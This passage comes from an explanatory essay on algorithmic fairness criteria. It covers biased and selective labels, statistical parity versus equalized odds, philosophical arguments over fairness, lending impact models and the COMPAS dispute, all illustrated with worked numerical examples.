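Biased labels can also make a good filter look bad. Imagine a filter that ignores the annotators' mistakes and has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% on the true labels in both groups. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the formula for what an auditor would measure. When the label errors are random among comments with the same true label, the measured TPR is an average of the real TPR and the real FPR, weighted by how many of the recorded positives are correct. Half of group A's are, so its measured TPR is

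0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

compared with 80% for group B. The filter fails equalized odds and seems to miss most of group A's toxic comments. An operator who "fixed" this would be training the filter to flag harmless ones.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the biased ruler effect and measures it in a different task, outlining regions of images. The researchers corrupted one subgroup's training outlines by a known amount and scored the model against both the corrupted and the clean versions. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% shrank the measured gap between subgroups from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. In another test, where the corrupted outlines were too large, the measured gap was 8.3 and the true gap was 1.7. The researchers warn that closing a measured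 gap could make the real one worse. Their score is the overlap between outlines, not an error rate for yes-or-no predictions, but the problem is the same.

### Do annotators' mistakes depend on the group?

Annotators often disagree about toxicity. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled social media posts. In 43% of the test posts with disagreement, annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". This disagreement doesn't matter to a platform that removes both, but for one that removes only hate speech, the true label depends on how the disagreement is resolved.

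Disagreement among annotators adds noise to the labels, but it produces group-dependent errors only if their views vary with who they are or whom a comment concerns. There is good evidence that they do. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied four datasets on toxicity and hate speech that record annotators' backgrounds. They found that gender and race consistently explained part of the polarization in ratings, meaning the tendency of ratings to cluster around two or more separate values. The differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people. But in the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the researchers grouped the annotators. They estimate that reliably attributing polarization to groups takes up to 20 annotators per comment, while many datasets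 have three to five.

Annotators' politics can matter too, although the direction of the effect depends on the material. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to call a post hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14). Annotators agreed on whether a post was hate speech 91% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.32, presumably because few posts were hateful and annotators would often agree on "no" by chance.

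In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found the opposite tendency for posts that attack Black people. They asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing. Participants also filled in questionnaires, including one that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The table shows the correlations between two traits and participants' ratings of how racist the posts were.

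| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts | Posts in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score for racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| More conservative | −0.44 | 0.08 (not quite significant) |

In toxicity detection, "group" can mean the people a comment is about or the people who wrote it. Annotators with racist beliefs under-report abuse that targets Black people, which lowers the recorded base rate of toxicity for comments about them. They also over-report racism in posts by speakers of African American English, which raises the recorded base rate for comments by them. A filter that satisfied equalized odds on such labels would protect Black readers too little and flag Black writers too often.

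The evidence for the first error is much stronger. A correlation of −0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.09 for less than 1%. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the effect was clearest for posts containing a reclaimed spelling of the n-word. Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate AAE posts as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in offensiveness ratings. Attitudes therefore explain only part of the higher false positive rates on AAE tweets, and recruiting annotators of a particular race may not be enough to remove the difference.

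A platform may not be able to settle the correct labels by asking the community concerned, because its members can disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had members of three communities judge 100 texts each, containing slurs that some members have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.15 among LGBTQIA+ annotators, 0.06 among Black annotators and 0.21 among women. Telling annotators to assume that the author belonged to their community barely raised agreement. The study is small, with 21 completed sets of annotations, and it recruited through networks for AI researchers. Chance and colleagues don't claim that it generalizes. Even so, it weakens the audit of reclaimed slurs described earlier, which treated the community's judgments as the correct labels.

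Some researchers have stopped looking for a single correct label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a measurement that depends on both the comment and the person who judged it. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) trains a model to predict how different groups of annotators would judge a comment about a given target, rather than the majority's verdict. The paper reports better predictions and smaller disparities on two toxicity datasets. But an auditor calculating a TPR still has to choose whose judgment counts as Y.

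### Labels that exist only for some people

In lending, the outcome is less open to dispute, but the lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. This is the selective labels problem, which courts also have with the defendants they detain.

An auditor who calculates error rates from approved applicants alone will always find equal rates across groups. The TPR is the lender's approval rate among people who would repay, and in a sample of approved applicants that rate is 100% for every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the measured gap in equal opportunity is therefore zero whatever the real gap is. The measured FPR is also 100% for every group, because the lender approved every defaulter in the sample.

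Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender approves 500 from each group, and 400 of each 500 repay. Approval rates are equal, so statistical parity holds, and repayment rates among approved applicants are equal too. In both groups, 40% of all applicants were approved and repaid. This share equals the base rate times the TPR, and many combinations of those two rates give 40%.

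| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repaid | 400 | 400 |
| Approved, and defaulted | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid (unobserved) | 100 | 400 |
| Rejected, and would have defaulted (unobserved) | 400 | 100 |
| TPR | 80% | 50% |
| FPR | 20% | 50% |

The lender judges the first group well and the second no better than chance, yet its records for the two groups are identical. Statistical parity doesn't reveal the problem either. To detect it, the lender would have to approve some people it would normally reject and see whether they repay. The lender would lose money on those who didn't, and a similar test in bail decisions could do much more harm.

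In policing, the label exists for everybody but is wrong for people whose crimes go undetected. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, argue that a court wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend, while the data only show whether the police arrested them again. They cite evidence that the police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same offence. Suppose 40% of defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy equalized odds on the records, but it would label defendants in the more heavily policed group high-risk 1.5 times as often.

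### Two assumptions about the data

The choice between the criteria depends partly on how far to trust the records. Friedler and colleagues (2016) named two opposing positions on that question in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the construct, the quality a decision maker cares about, from the observed data that stand in for it. In the examples above, actual toxicity is the construct and the annotators' label is the observation.

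"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the construct and the recorded labels are essentially the same. In the label-bias example, this would mean that 20% of group A's comments and 10% of group B's really are toxic. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups don't differ in the construct. In the example, this would mean that both groups write toxic comments at the same rate and the annotators caused the difference in the labels. These are assumptions rather than findings because the construct is usually unobservable. They are compatible only if the recorded base rates are equal.

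Yeom and Tschantz link each assumption to one of the criteria. They start from a concern about disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between groups in a model's positive-prediction rates is larger than the gap in their true base rates. They say that an assumption motivates a fairness test if, whenever the assumption is true, every perfect model passes the test and no model that passes amplifies a disparity.

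Under the "we're all equal" assumption, statistical parity meets both requirements. A model that satisfies it has no gap in positive-prediction rates, so it can't amplify a disparity. A perfect model also satisfies it, because each group's positive-prediction rate equals its true base rate, and the base rates are equal under this assumption.

Under "what you see is what you get", the recorded labels are the true ones, and equalized odds meets both requirements. The gap between groups in positive-prediction rates equals the true base-rate gap times J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J is never more than 1, so the prediction gap is never larger than the true gap. A perfect model also satisfies equalized odds, because its error rates are zero in every group.

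Each criterion does badly when its assumption is wrong. If the true base rates are 30% and 10%, a model that satisfies statistical parity can be at most 90% accurate, averaged over the two groups, which follows from Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on errors. If the labels are biased, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify a disparity. In the label-bias example, the filter's flag rates differ by 7 points between the groups, although the true gap is zero.

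This is why people who agree about what discrimination is can still disagree about the test, and part of their dispute is factual. The filter's 7-point gap is acceptable by this standard only if the true gap is at least 7 points, so at least 70 of the 100 disputed comments must actually be toxic. A platform could estimate how many are toxic by having careful readers judge a sample. Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to be exactly true in practice, and they propose a range of intermediate ones, depending on how biased the data are against a group.

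The argument should convince only people who accept its starting point, and disparity amplification is a fairly weak standard. It compares the sizes of two gaps but not their direction. If 30% of group A's comments and 10% of group B's are toxic, a filter that flagged 10% of group A's and 30% of group B's would not count as amplifying the disparity. Yeom and Tschantz say that their standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. It misses differences in error rates, and a decision maker who wants to correct a historical wrong may have good reason to amplify a disparity that benefits an oppressed group. Others also pair the assumptions and criteria differently. Binns (2020), for example, matches "what you see is what you get" with calibration, on the grounds that calibrated scores never rank a less qualified applicant above a more qualified one. Yeom and Tschantz reply that a calibrated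 score can still amplify a disparity once someone applies a cutoff to it.

### Can a fairness constraint correct biased training data?

Biased labels can be a reason to distrust a fairness criterion, but Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether imposing one could undo the bias. If the training data misrepresent one group, the classifier that is most accurate on those data may perform poorly in reality, and a fairness constraint might steer training back towards the classifier that is best on the true labels.

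Their model has an advantaged group with correct data and a disadvantaged group with biased data. On correct data, the best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in each, with its errors spread at random. The true base rates are therefore equal, as "we're all equal" assumes. In the disadvantaged group's data, some people whose true label is positive are missing at random, some are labeled negative at random, or both.

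Suppose a lender has data on 3,000 people from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one. Half of each group would repay. The best classifier approves half of each group and is correct for 80% of the people it approves and 80% of those it rejects. But the records wrongly show half of the smaller group's repayers as defaulters. Of the 500 people the best classifier approves in the smaller group, 400 would repay, but the records show only 200 repayers and 300 defaulters. A learner that minimizes errors on the records would reject all 500.

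| Best classifier | Larger group | Smaller group, true labels | Smaller group, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Equal opportunity prevents the lender from rejecting the whole smaller group. The recorded repayers in that group are a random half of the real ones, so the best classifier approves 80% of them, the same as in the larger group, and satisfies the constraint. Rejecting the whole smaller group would make its TPR zero, so the lender would have to reject the whole larger group too. Measured against the records, this would remove 100 errors in the smaller group but add 900 in the larger one, so the best classifier makes fewer recorded errors.

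A learner that enforces equalized odds on these biased labels must reject the best classifier. The labels record 250 repayers as defaulters, and the best classifier approves most of them, which raises its measured false positive rate to 40%.

Blum and Stangl summarize which constraints recover the best classifier as follows.

| Constraint | True positives missing | True positives labelled negative | Both |
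|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Statistical parity | No | No | No |

Each "yes" holds only if the disadvantaged group is small enough and the best classifier is accurate enough. For example, equal opportunity works for any amount of bias less than total if the group supplies at most a third of the data and the best classifier's error rate is below 25%. The result also assumes unlimited data.

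The "no" for statistical parity in the middle column is too strong. In the lending example, the best classifier approves 50% of both groups, so it satisfies parity on the records, and by the same arithmetic it does better than rejecting everybody. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which the parity constraint recovers the best classifier, and the example meets them. Parity does fail when positives are missing. If half of the smaller group's true positives disappear from the data, a classifier that selects the right people will select a smaller share of that group's remaining members, which violates parity on the records.

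Sharma and Deshpande also show that the inequalities Blum and Stangl give for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. They extend the result to errors that vary from case to case within a limit, and to classifiers that may abstain on uncertain cases. When bias enters the data at several stages, they find that the constraint can undo the bias from only a limited number of them. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that firms can sometimes do better with a fair algorithm than with one that maximizes accuracy on biased data.

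The toxicity example has the opposite kind of error, since the annotators marked harmless comments as toxic. If the mistakes are random, the comments still marked harmless are a fair sample of the truly harmless ones, so the measured FPR is right and the measured TPR is wrong. The right constraint would then be equal FPRs, and equal opportunity would do damage. An operator therefore needs to know the direction of the label errors before choosing a constraint to correct them.

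Testing this requires a dataset with both true and biased labels, so researchers usually take an ordinary dataset and corrupt it themselves. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped an increasing share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and retrained models without any fairness constraint. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, for logistic regression.

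| Share of positives flipped | Adult, by gender | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 67% |
| 20% | 76% | 68% |
| 80% | 73% | 58% |
| All | 73% | 55% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels did almost no harm, which fits the theory. In the lending example, the learner starts rejecting people it should approve in the smaller group only when the records list more than 37.5% of that group's repayers as defaulters. Above that threshold, recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers among those people. A fairness constraint has little to correct below it.

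The most important assumption is that the label errors are random. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, simulates lending without that assumption, using a measure of repayment that is shifted against one group. Enforcing statistical parity removed every disparity between the groups, while every other constraint failed because it relied on the distorted label. Equal opportunity, which Blum and Stangl recommend, probably failed because the shift takes the positive label away from borderline cases first, so the people who keep it are no longer a random sample of those who deserve it. According to the thesis, parity's complete success was an artefact of the way the simulation introduced the bias.

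Annotators' errors are also unlikely to be random. They seem to cluster on particular features, such as reclaimed slurs, which a filter can learn. The filter in the first example learned them and flagged 80 of the 100 mislabelled comments. Its measured FPR was 10% in both groups, so it would have satisfied even the constraint that suits that direction of error.

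## Which criterion fits which harm?

Correct labels would settle only part of the dispute over the two criteria. Even if careful readers agreed on which of the 2,000 comments in the running example were toxic, people could still disagree about whether the two groups should have equal flag rates or equal error rates. That disagreement is about what fairness requires, and philosophers have joined computer scientists in arguing about it.

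### What statistical parity permits and forbids

Dwork and colleagues described three ways to satisfy statistical parity and still treat people unfairly.

An employer can hire the same share of two groups and still, out of ignorance, choose the less talented members of one. Suppose a minority culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented students towards finance, while the majority culture does the opposite. A firm that looks for talent among finance graduates will then hire the less talented minority students, even if it hires both groups at the same rate. An employer can also do this deliberately, choosing unqualified members of a group so that their poor results seem to justify discrimination later. In a milder version, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but takes little care to invite the strongest. Similarly,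 an advertiser can show an advert to equal shares of two groups, but choose likely buyers in one and people who almost certainly don't want the product in the other.

Checking for equal error rates would reveal all three, if anyone had reliable labels for talent or interest. But equal error rates, like parity, can hold between two groups overall and still fail badly for part of each, such as the women in both.

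These examples show that parity is not enough to make a classifier fair, but not whether a fair classifier must satisfy it. A stronger objection, from Hardt and colleagues, is that parity can reject even a perfect predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory". The usual reply is that the base rates may themselves result from discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues separate statistical bias, where the data describe the world inaccurately, from societal bias, where the data accurately describe an unjust world. They note that even a perfect measurement of crime would reflect how a society has chosen to define crime. On this view, a perfect predictor has no flaw as a predictor, but a decision maker who acts on its predictions may still perpetuate past injustice.

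### When the unequal outcome is the injustice

In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examined the arguments of Dwork, Hardt and their colleagues against parity and found them rather weak. Räz also argued that parity has a distinctive role in thinking about fairness. Parity doesn't take the groups' base rates as given, whereas equalized odds and calibration both let a difference in base rates carry through into the decisions.

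Dwork and colleagues object to statistical parity, but they also explain what can go wrong without it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and credit records divide everyone into two clusters. The weaker cluster has 90 people from the minority and 90 from the majority, and the stronger one has 10 and 810. A lender shows the stronger cluster an advert for a better loan, which seems fair because people with similar records see the same advert. But a lender that dislikes the minority can show the weaker cluster an insulting advert, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority while still treating everyone within a cluster alike.

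Parity would prevent this, but if people with similar records must see similar adverts and both groups must see the better one equally often, the lender has to show almost everybody the same mix. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the rule about similar people within each group and relaxing it between groups. In effect, the lender matches the strongest members of the minority with the strongest members of the majority, and so on down. They connect this with one idea behind affirmative action, that a score may not reflect potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. The matching also stops an employer from filling its quota with a group's weakest candidates.

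Some philosophers hold nearly the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Eva (2022) argues that average scores should mirror each group's base rate, because it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The entry gives airport security as a counterexample. Airports scan everyone's bags even though passengers are not equally likely to carry something forbidden, and many people see this as fair because it ignores the difference.

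Still, an unjust base rate is not by itself a reason for parity. If a polluting factory has given one neighbourhood more asthma than another, equal rates of referral to a specialist could mean referring fewer residents of the harder-hit neighbourhood, which would not repair the injustice. Parity fits best when nearly everyone wants the positive prediction, when the extra people who receive it benefit about as much as the others, and when the group as a whole gains if more of its members get it. Hiring comes closest to meeting these conditions, and *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) notes that people in human resources are among those who use the criterion in practice.

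### Equal error rates as equal care

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues for looking at errors. Any cutoff trades false positives against false negatives, and a decision maker's choice of cutoff reflects how much each kind of mistake matters to them. If the balance between the two error rates differs between groups, the decision maker may be giving one group's interests less weight.

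In the running example, the filter's FPR is half its false negative rate in both groups (10% against 20%). The platform then enforced statistical parity with a strict cutoff for group A and a lenient one for group B. The FPR became about a fifth of the false negative rate in group A (7% against 37%) and slightly more than the false negative rate in group B (17% against 15%). Someone applying Hellman's test would ask why the platform was so much readier to delete harmless comments about group B. There may be a good answer, because Hellman treats an unequal ratio as evidence of unfairness, not proof.

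Two later proposals, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, develop this idea. Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they too treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Lazar and Stone (2023) call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. Their standard avoids the levelling-down problem because making predictions worse for the advantaged group does not help meet it.

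### Filbert's grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes the most direct argument against equal error rates. Long imagines a teacher who gives each paper in a two-section course an A or a B, and 80% of the Bs are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given wrongly | 2 | 4 |
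| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of deserved As that got a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. If a B counts as the positive prediction, the false positive rate in section 2 is four times as high as in section 1, and Filbert complains that the grading is unfair to his section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he were in section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. Long argues that members of a group have a complaint of unfair procedure about their group's treatment only if they have reason to prefer belonging to the other group, and that without such a complaint there is no unfairness. Suppose the teacher had been harsher on section 1 and given it 12 Bs, three of them wrongly. Section 2 would still have the higher false positive rate (40% against 15%), but Filbert would be better off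 in section 2.

Long also thinks equal error rates appeal to people because they suit a different situation, one where it is already known who deserves what. If 150 people are known to be fit for a trip and 30 must stay behind, a fair lottery gives each of the 150 the same chance of missing out. But a classifier is useful only when nobody knows who deserves what. Long says the decision maker should then apply one standard of evidence to everybody, unless mistakes are worse for some groups than for others.

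Filbert's case works because moving to another section doesn't change the paper. Under a single rubric, the numbers come out as they do only if the A papers in section 2 are harder to tell from B papers, which is nobody's fault. Race, dialect and neighbourhood, by contrast, can change the record itself. A defendant may have good reason to think that a white person who behaved identically would have fewer recorded arrests and therefore a lower score. In those cases, Long's first premise, that a higher FPR gives people no reason to prefer being in the other group, is doubtful. Long would call such a score miscalibrated as a measure of crime and correct it for that reason, so the two sides often recommend the same change.

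### How the spread of risk changes error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and others object that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, as well as on how the decision maker treats people. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) gives a clean example. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. A predictor uses only the label, predicting heads if the chance is above 50%, and no predictor could do better.

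In Room A, 12 people flip coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 flip coins with a 12.5% chance. In Room B, 10 people flip coins with a 60% chance of heads and 10 flip coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land in exactly those proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Positive-prediction rate | 60% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
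| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Room A contains easy cases and room B contains close calls. The two rooms have equal base rates, but the predictor still fails both statistical parity and equalized odds. Hedden considers eleven proposed criteria and finds that this fair predictor can violate all of them except calibration within groups, so none of the other ten can be a requirement of fairness.

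Corbett-Davies and Goel want to compare people at the margin. If an employer is fair, the least promising woman it hires should be as promising as the least promising man. Error rates average over everybody, including people far from the cutoff, so they can differ even when the employer treats marginal candidates identically. Enforcing equalized odds in the rooms would mean randomly overriding predictions in room A until its error rates were as high as room B's. Room A would then have 8 mistakes instead of 4, and room B would still have 8. If room A's people were the disadvantaged group, the constraint would hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Goel warned of this danger in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*.

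A calibrated score with a single cutoff usually produces a higher FPR in the group with the higher base rate. Long claims that it always does, but the FPR also depends on how risk is spread within each group. Suppose half of one group has a 90% chance of being positive and half a 10% chance, while in the other group half have a 60% chance and half a 30% chance. The base rates are 50% and 45%. With a cutoff at 50%, the FPR is 10% in the first group and 36% in the second.

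### Replies to the coin argument

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply to Hedden in *People are not coins*. Hertweck (2023) summarizes their objection as the claim that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label is a fact about that coin, whereas a credit or reoffending score is a generalization from how other people behaved. Hedden agrees that the coin example is unrealistic, since room membership has no history of oppression behind it and doesn't affect anybody's coin. But Hedden claims only that the criteria are not necessary for fairness, which one counterexample is enough to show. A failed criterion can still be evidence of unfairness.

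The strength of the evidence depends on why one group's scores are bunched in the middle. Suppose that in room B, six of the ten coins labelled 60% always land heads and the other four never do. The labels would still be calibrated, even though a closer look at the coins could have produced more accurate ones. Similarly, a lender that collects detailed data on one group and hardly any on another can have calibrated scores for both but make far more mistakes about the second. Checking calibration doesn't reveal this neglect. Comparing error rates does reveal the gap, but can't show whether it comes from neglect or from the group being harder to predict, so an auditor would have to check whether better data were available.

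Hu (2025), whose argument the Stanford encyclopedia also reports, criticizes calibration, the one criterion that the coin example doesn't rule out. Hedden requires calibration so that a score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. But people belong to many groups at once. A score can be calibrated for Black and white defendants, and for men and women, and still overstate the risk of older defendants. Unless a score predicts perfectly, it can't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to, so Hu denies that it means the same thing for everybody.

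*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions another assumption behind the conflict between the criteria, that people's behaviour is fixed. Its remedy is to adjust the stakes of being classified. This could help in lending or tax enforcement, where incentives affect what people do, but not with a disease or a defendant's past record.

### Two causes with identical numbers

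Hardt and colleagues proved that an auditor who finds a gap can't always learn its cause from predictions, groups and labels. They constructed two situations that have different causes but the same statistics, so no criterion based only on those statistics, including their own, can distinguish them.

A lending example illustrates the proof. Two groups are the same size, and 88% of group A and 12% of group B repay their loans. In the first situation, the lender summarizes each applicant's payment history as a number, which averages +1 among people who will repay and −1 among people who won't, with the same random noise in both groups. Because the repayment rates are so different, the lender can predict better by adding a point for everyone in group A and subtracting a point for everyone in group B. Two applicants with the same history then get different scores if they belong to different groups,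 which looks like profiling.

In the second situation, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is an applicant's wealth. Group A is richer on average. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to subtract a point from everybody in group A and add one for everybody in group B, so equally wealthy applicants from different groups get different scores.

| | Most accurate score | Score adjusted for equalized odds |
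|---|---|---|
| First situation | Payment history, plus or minus a point for group | Payment history alone |
| Second situation | Wealth alone | Wealth, minus or plus a point for group |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Passes |
| Statistical parity | Fails | Fails |
| Same score, same chance of repayment | Passes | Fails |

The last three rows apply to both situations, because the joint distribution of group, label and both scores is identical. Equalized odds seems right in the first situation, where it rules out profiling, and questionable in the second, where it requires the lender to treat equally wealthy people differently. Calibration has the reverse problem. All four scores violate statistical parity. To settle the matter, an auditor with the applicants' data on history and wealth would still need to know what the columns mean and what causes what, including how the lender got its numbers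 and why the groups differ.

### Matching a criterion to a harm

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm depending on their morally arbitrary traits. If the justifying feature is the true label, this principle leads to equalized odds. If it is the risk that the evidence supports, the principle leads towards Long's single standard. If nothing about the people justifies unequal outcomes, the principle leads to statistical parity.

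The choice of criterion depends on whether the harm comes from the error or from the positive prediction itself, whether the gap in base rates between groups is real, and whether that gap is unjust. The answers below are judgments about typical cases.

| Harm | Error or positive prediction? | Is the base-rate gap real? | Is the gap unjust? | Best starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment removed | Error | Often partly the annotators' doing | Matters little to the writer | Equal FPR |
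| Abuse left online | Error, and the total amount of abuse | Often real | Yes, the abuse is the wrong | At least equal TPR |
| No job offer | Both | Hard to know | Often | Parity as a check, with equal TPR |
| Loan refused, or granted and not repaid | Error in either direction | Partly | Often | Equal opportunity, limited by effects on borrowers |
| Detention before trial | Both | Partly, since arrests are not crimes | Often | Neither alone |
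| Disease missed | Error | Usually | Sometimes | Cutoffs based on benefit to the patient |

#### Comments removed and abuse left up

Removing a harmless comment does its writer the same harm whatever other members of the group write, so the natural comparison is between writers of harmless comments. Long's objection is weaker here than in most areas. The image filter received the same messages in AAVE and in standard English, and it wrongly flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAVE, so people who write in AAVE have a reason to wish it treated them as members of the other group.

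Equal TPRs may not be enough if the harm is the amount of abuse people are exposed to. The filter in the running example catches 80% of toxic comments about each group, which leaves 60 online about group A and 20 about group B. To leave only 20 about group A, the filter would have to catch 93% of the toxic comments about that group, and it would probably remove more harmless ones too. Statistical parity widens the gap, because flagging 24% of the comments about each group leaves 110 toxic comments online about group A and 15 about group B.

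#### Hiring and admissions

A job is a benefit even to someone hired by mistake, and who holds the good jobs affects people beyond the applicants. The labels are usually past managers' ratings, which may be biased. All three judgments therefore give parity some support. Dwork's examples show why parity shouldn't be the only criterion. Where an employer can estimate true positive rates, requiring them to be equal across groups protects a group from having its weakest candidates chosen.

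Statistical parity also doesn't measure what happens after selection. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, measure fairness by how much people gain on average. They value completing college at an illustrative $170,000 and, in the simplest version of their example, every other outcome at nothing. Suppose a college admits 80% of each group, but the completion rate among admitted students is 20 percentage points lower in the protected group. Statistical parity holds, but applicants from that group gain $27,200 less on average (0.8 × 0.2 × $170,000). Satisfying equalized odds as well would not guarantee equal gains. Changing who gets in wouldn't remove the cause either, and Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college has to raise completion rates.

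#### Credit

Equal opportunity directly addresses the harm of refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it. But a loan that somebody can't repay is also a harm, so approving more people can backfire.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a lending rule changes a group's average credit score after one round of loans, when repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. For example, suppose repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it breaks even at a higher chance of repayment, 80%.

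| Chance of repayment | People | Expected change in score per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 75% | 200 | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 300 | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 20% | 400 | −105 | −3 |

A lender that cares only about profit approves 10% of the group, and the group's average score rises by 5.25 points. If parity requires the lender to match another group's 30% approval rate, the average rises by 9 points, so parity helps. If the other group's rate is 60%, the lender also has to approve everyone with a 50% chance of repaying, and the average falls by 2.25 points, which leaves the group worse off than it would be without parity.

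Liu and colleagues found that statistical parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, raise it by less than a profit-maximizing lender would, or lower it, depending on the groups' scores and the costs. They also found that the criteria do better when the scores underestimate a group. Scores plausibly underestimate some borrowers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that immigrant communities have often lent money informally, and formal credit records don't count those repaid loans.

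The model tracks a single number for one round and leaves out what borrowers do with the money, but it shows that a regulator can't judge a lending rule by approval rates or error rates alone. In their mortgage example, Fadina and Schmidt recommend making default less damaging as well as adjusting approval rates. Reducing the harm from default would also make it safer to approve more people.

#### Pretrial detention and COMPAS

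COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It doesn't use race. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. It counted scores from 5 to 10 as higher risk, though according to Long, COMPAS itself doesn't divide scores this way. The bottom three rows of the table follow from the reported rates.

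| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher risk, among those not rearrested (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Lower risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Higher risk, among all | 59% | 35% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk (PPV) | about 63% | about 59% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.27 | 0.29 |

ProPublica called the COMPAS risk score biased because Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white defendants who were not rearrested to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both factual claims are correct, and because the two groups were rearrested at different rates, no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides.

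The definitions can easily obscure the disagreement. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry defines the FPR as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which is one minus the PPV. This rate is slightly higher for white defendants, at about 41% against 37% for Black defendants.

J is nearly the same for the two races, so COMPAS separated people who were rearrested from people who were not to about the same degree in both. But the balance of errors differs: the FPR is 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and half of it for white defendants, which would be a warning sign under Hellman's test. The 24-point gap in higher-risk labels is twice the base-rate gap, and it would be only about 3.5 points if both races had white defendants' error rates.

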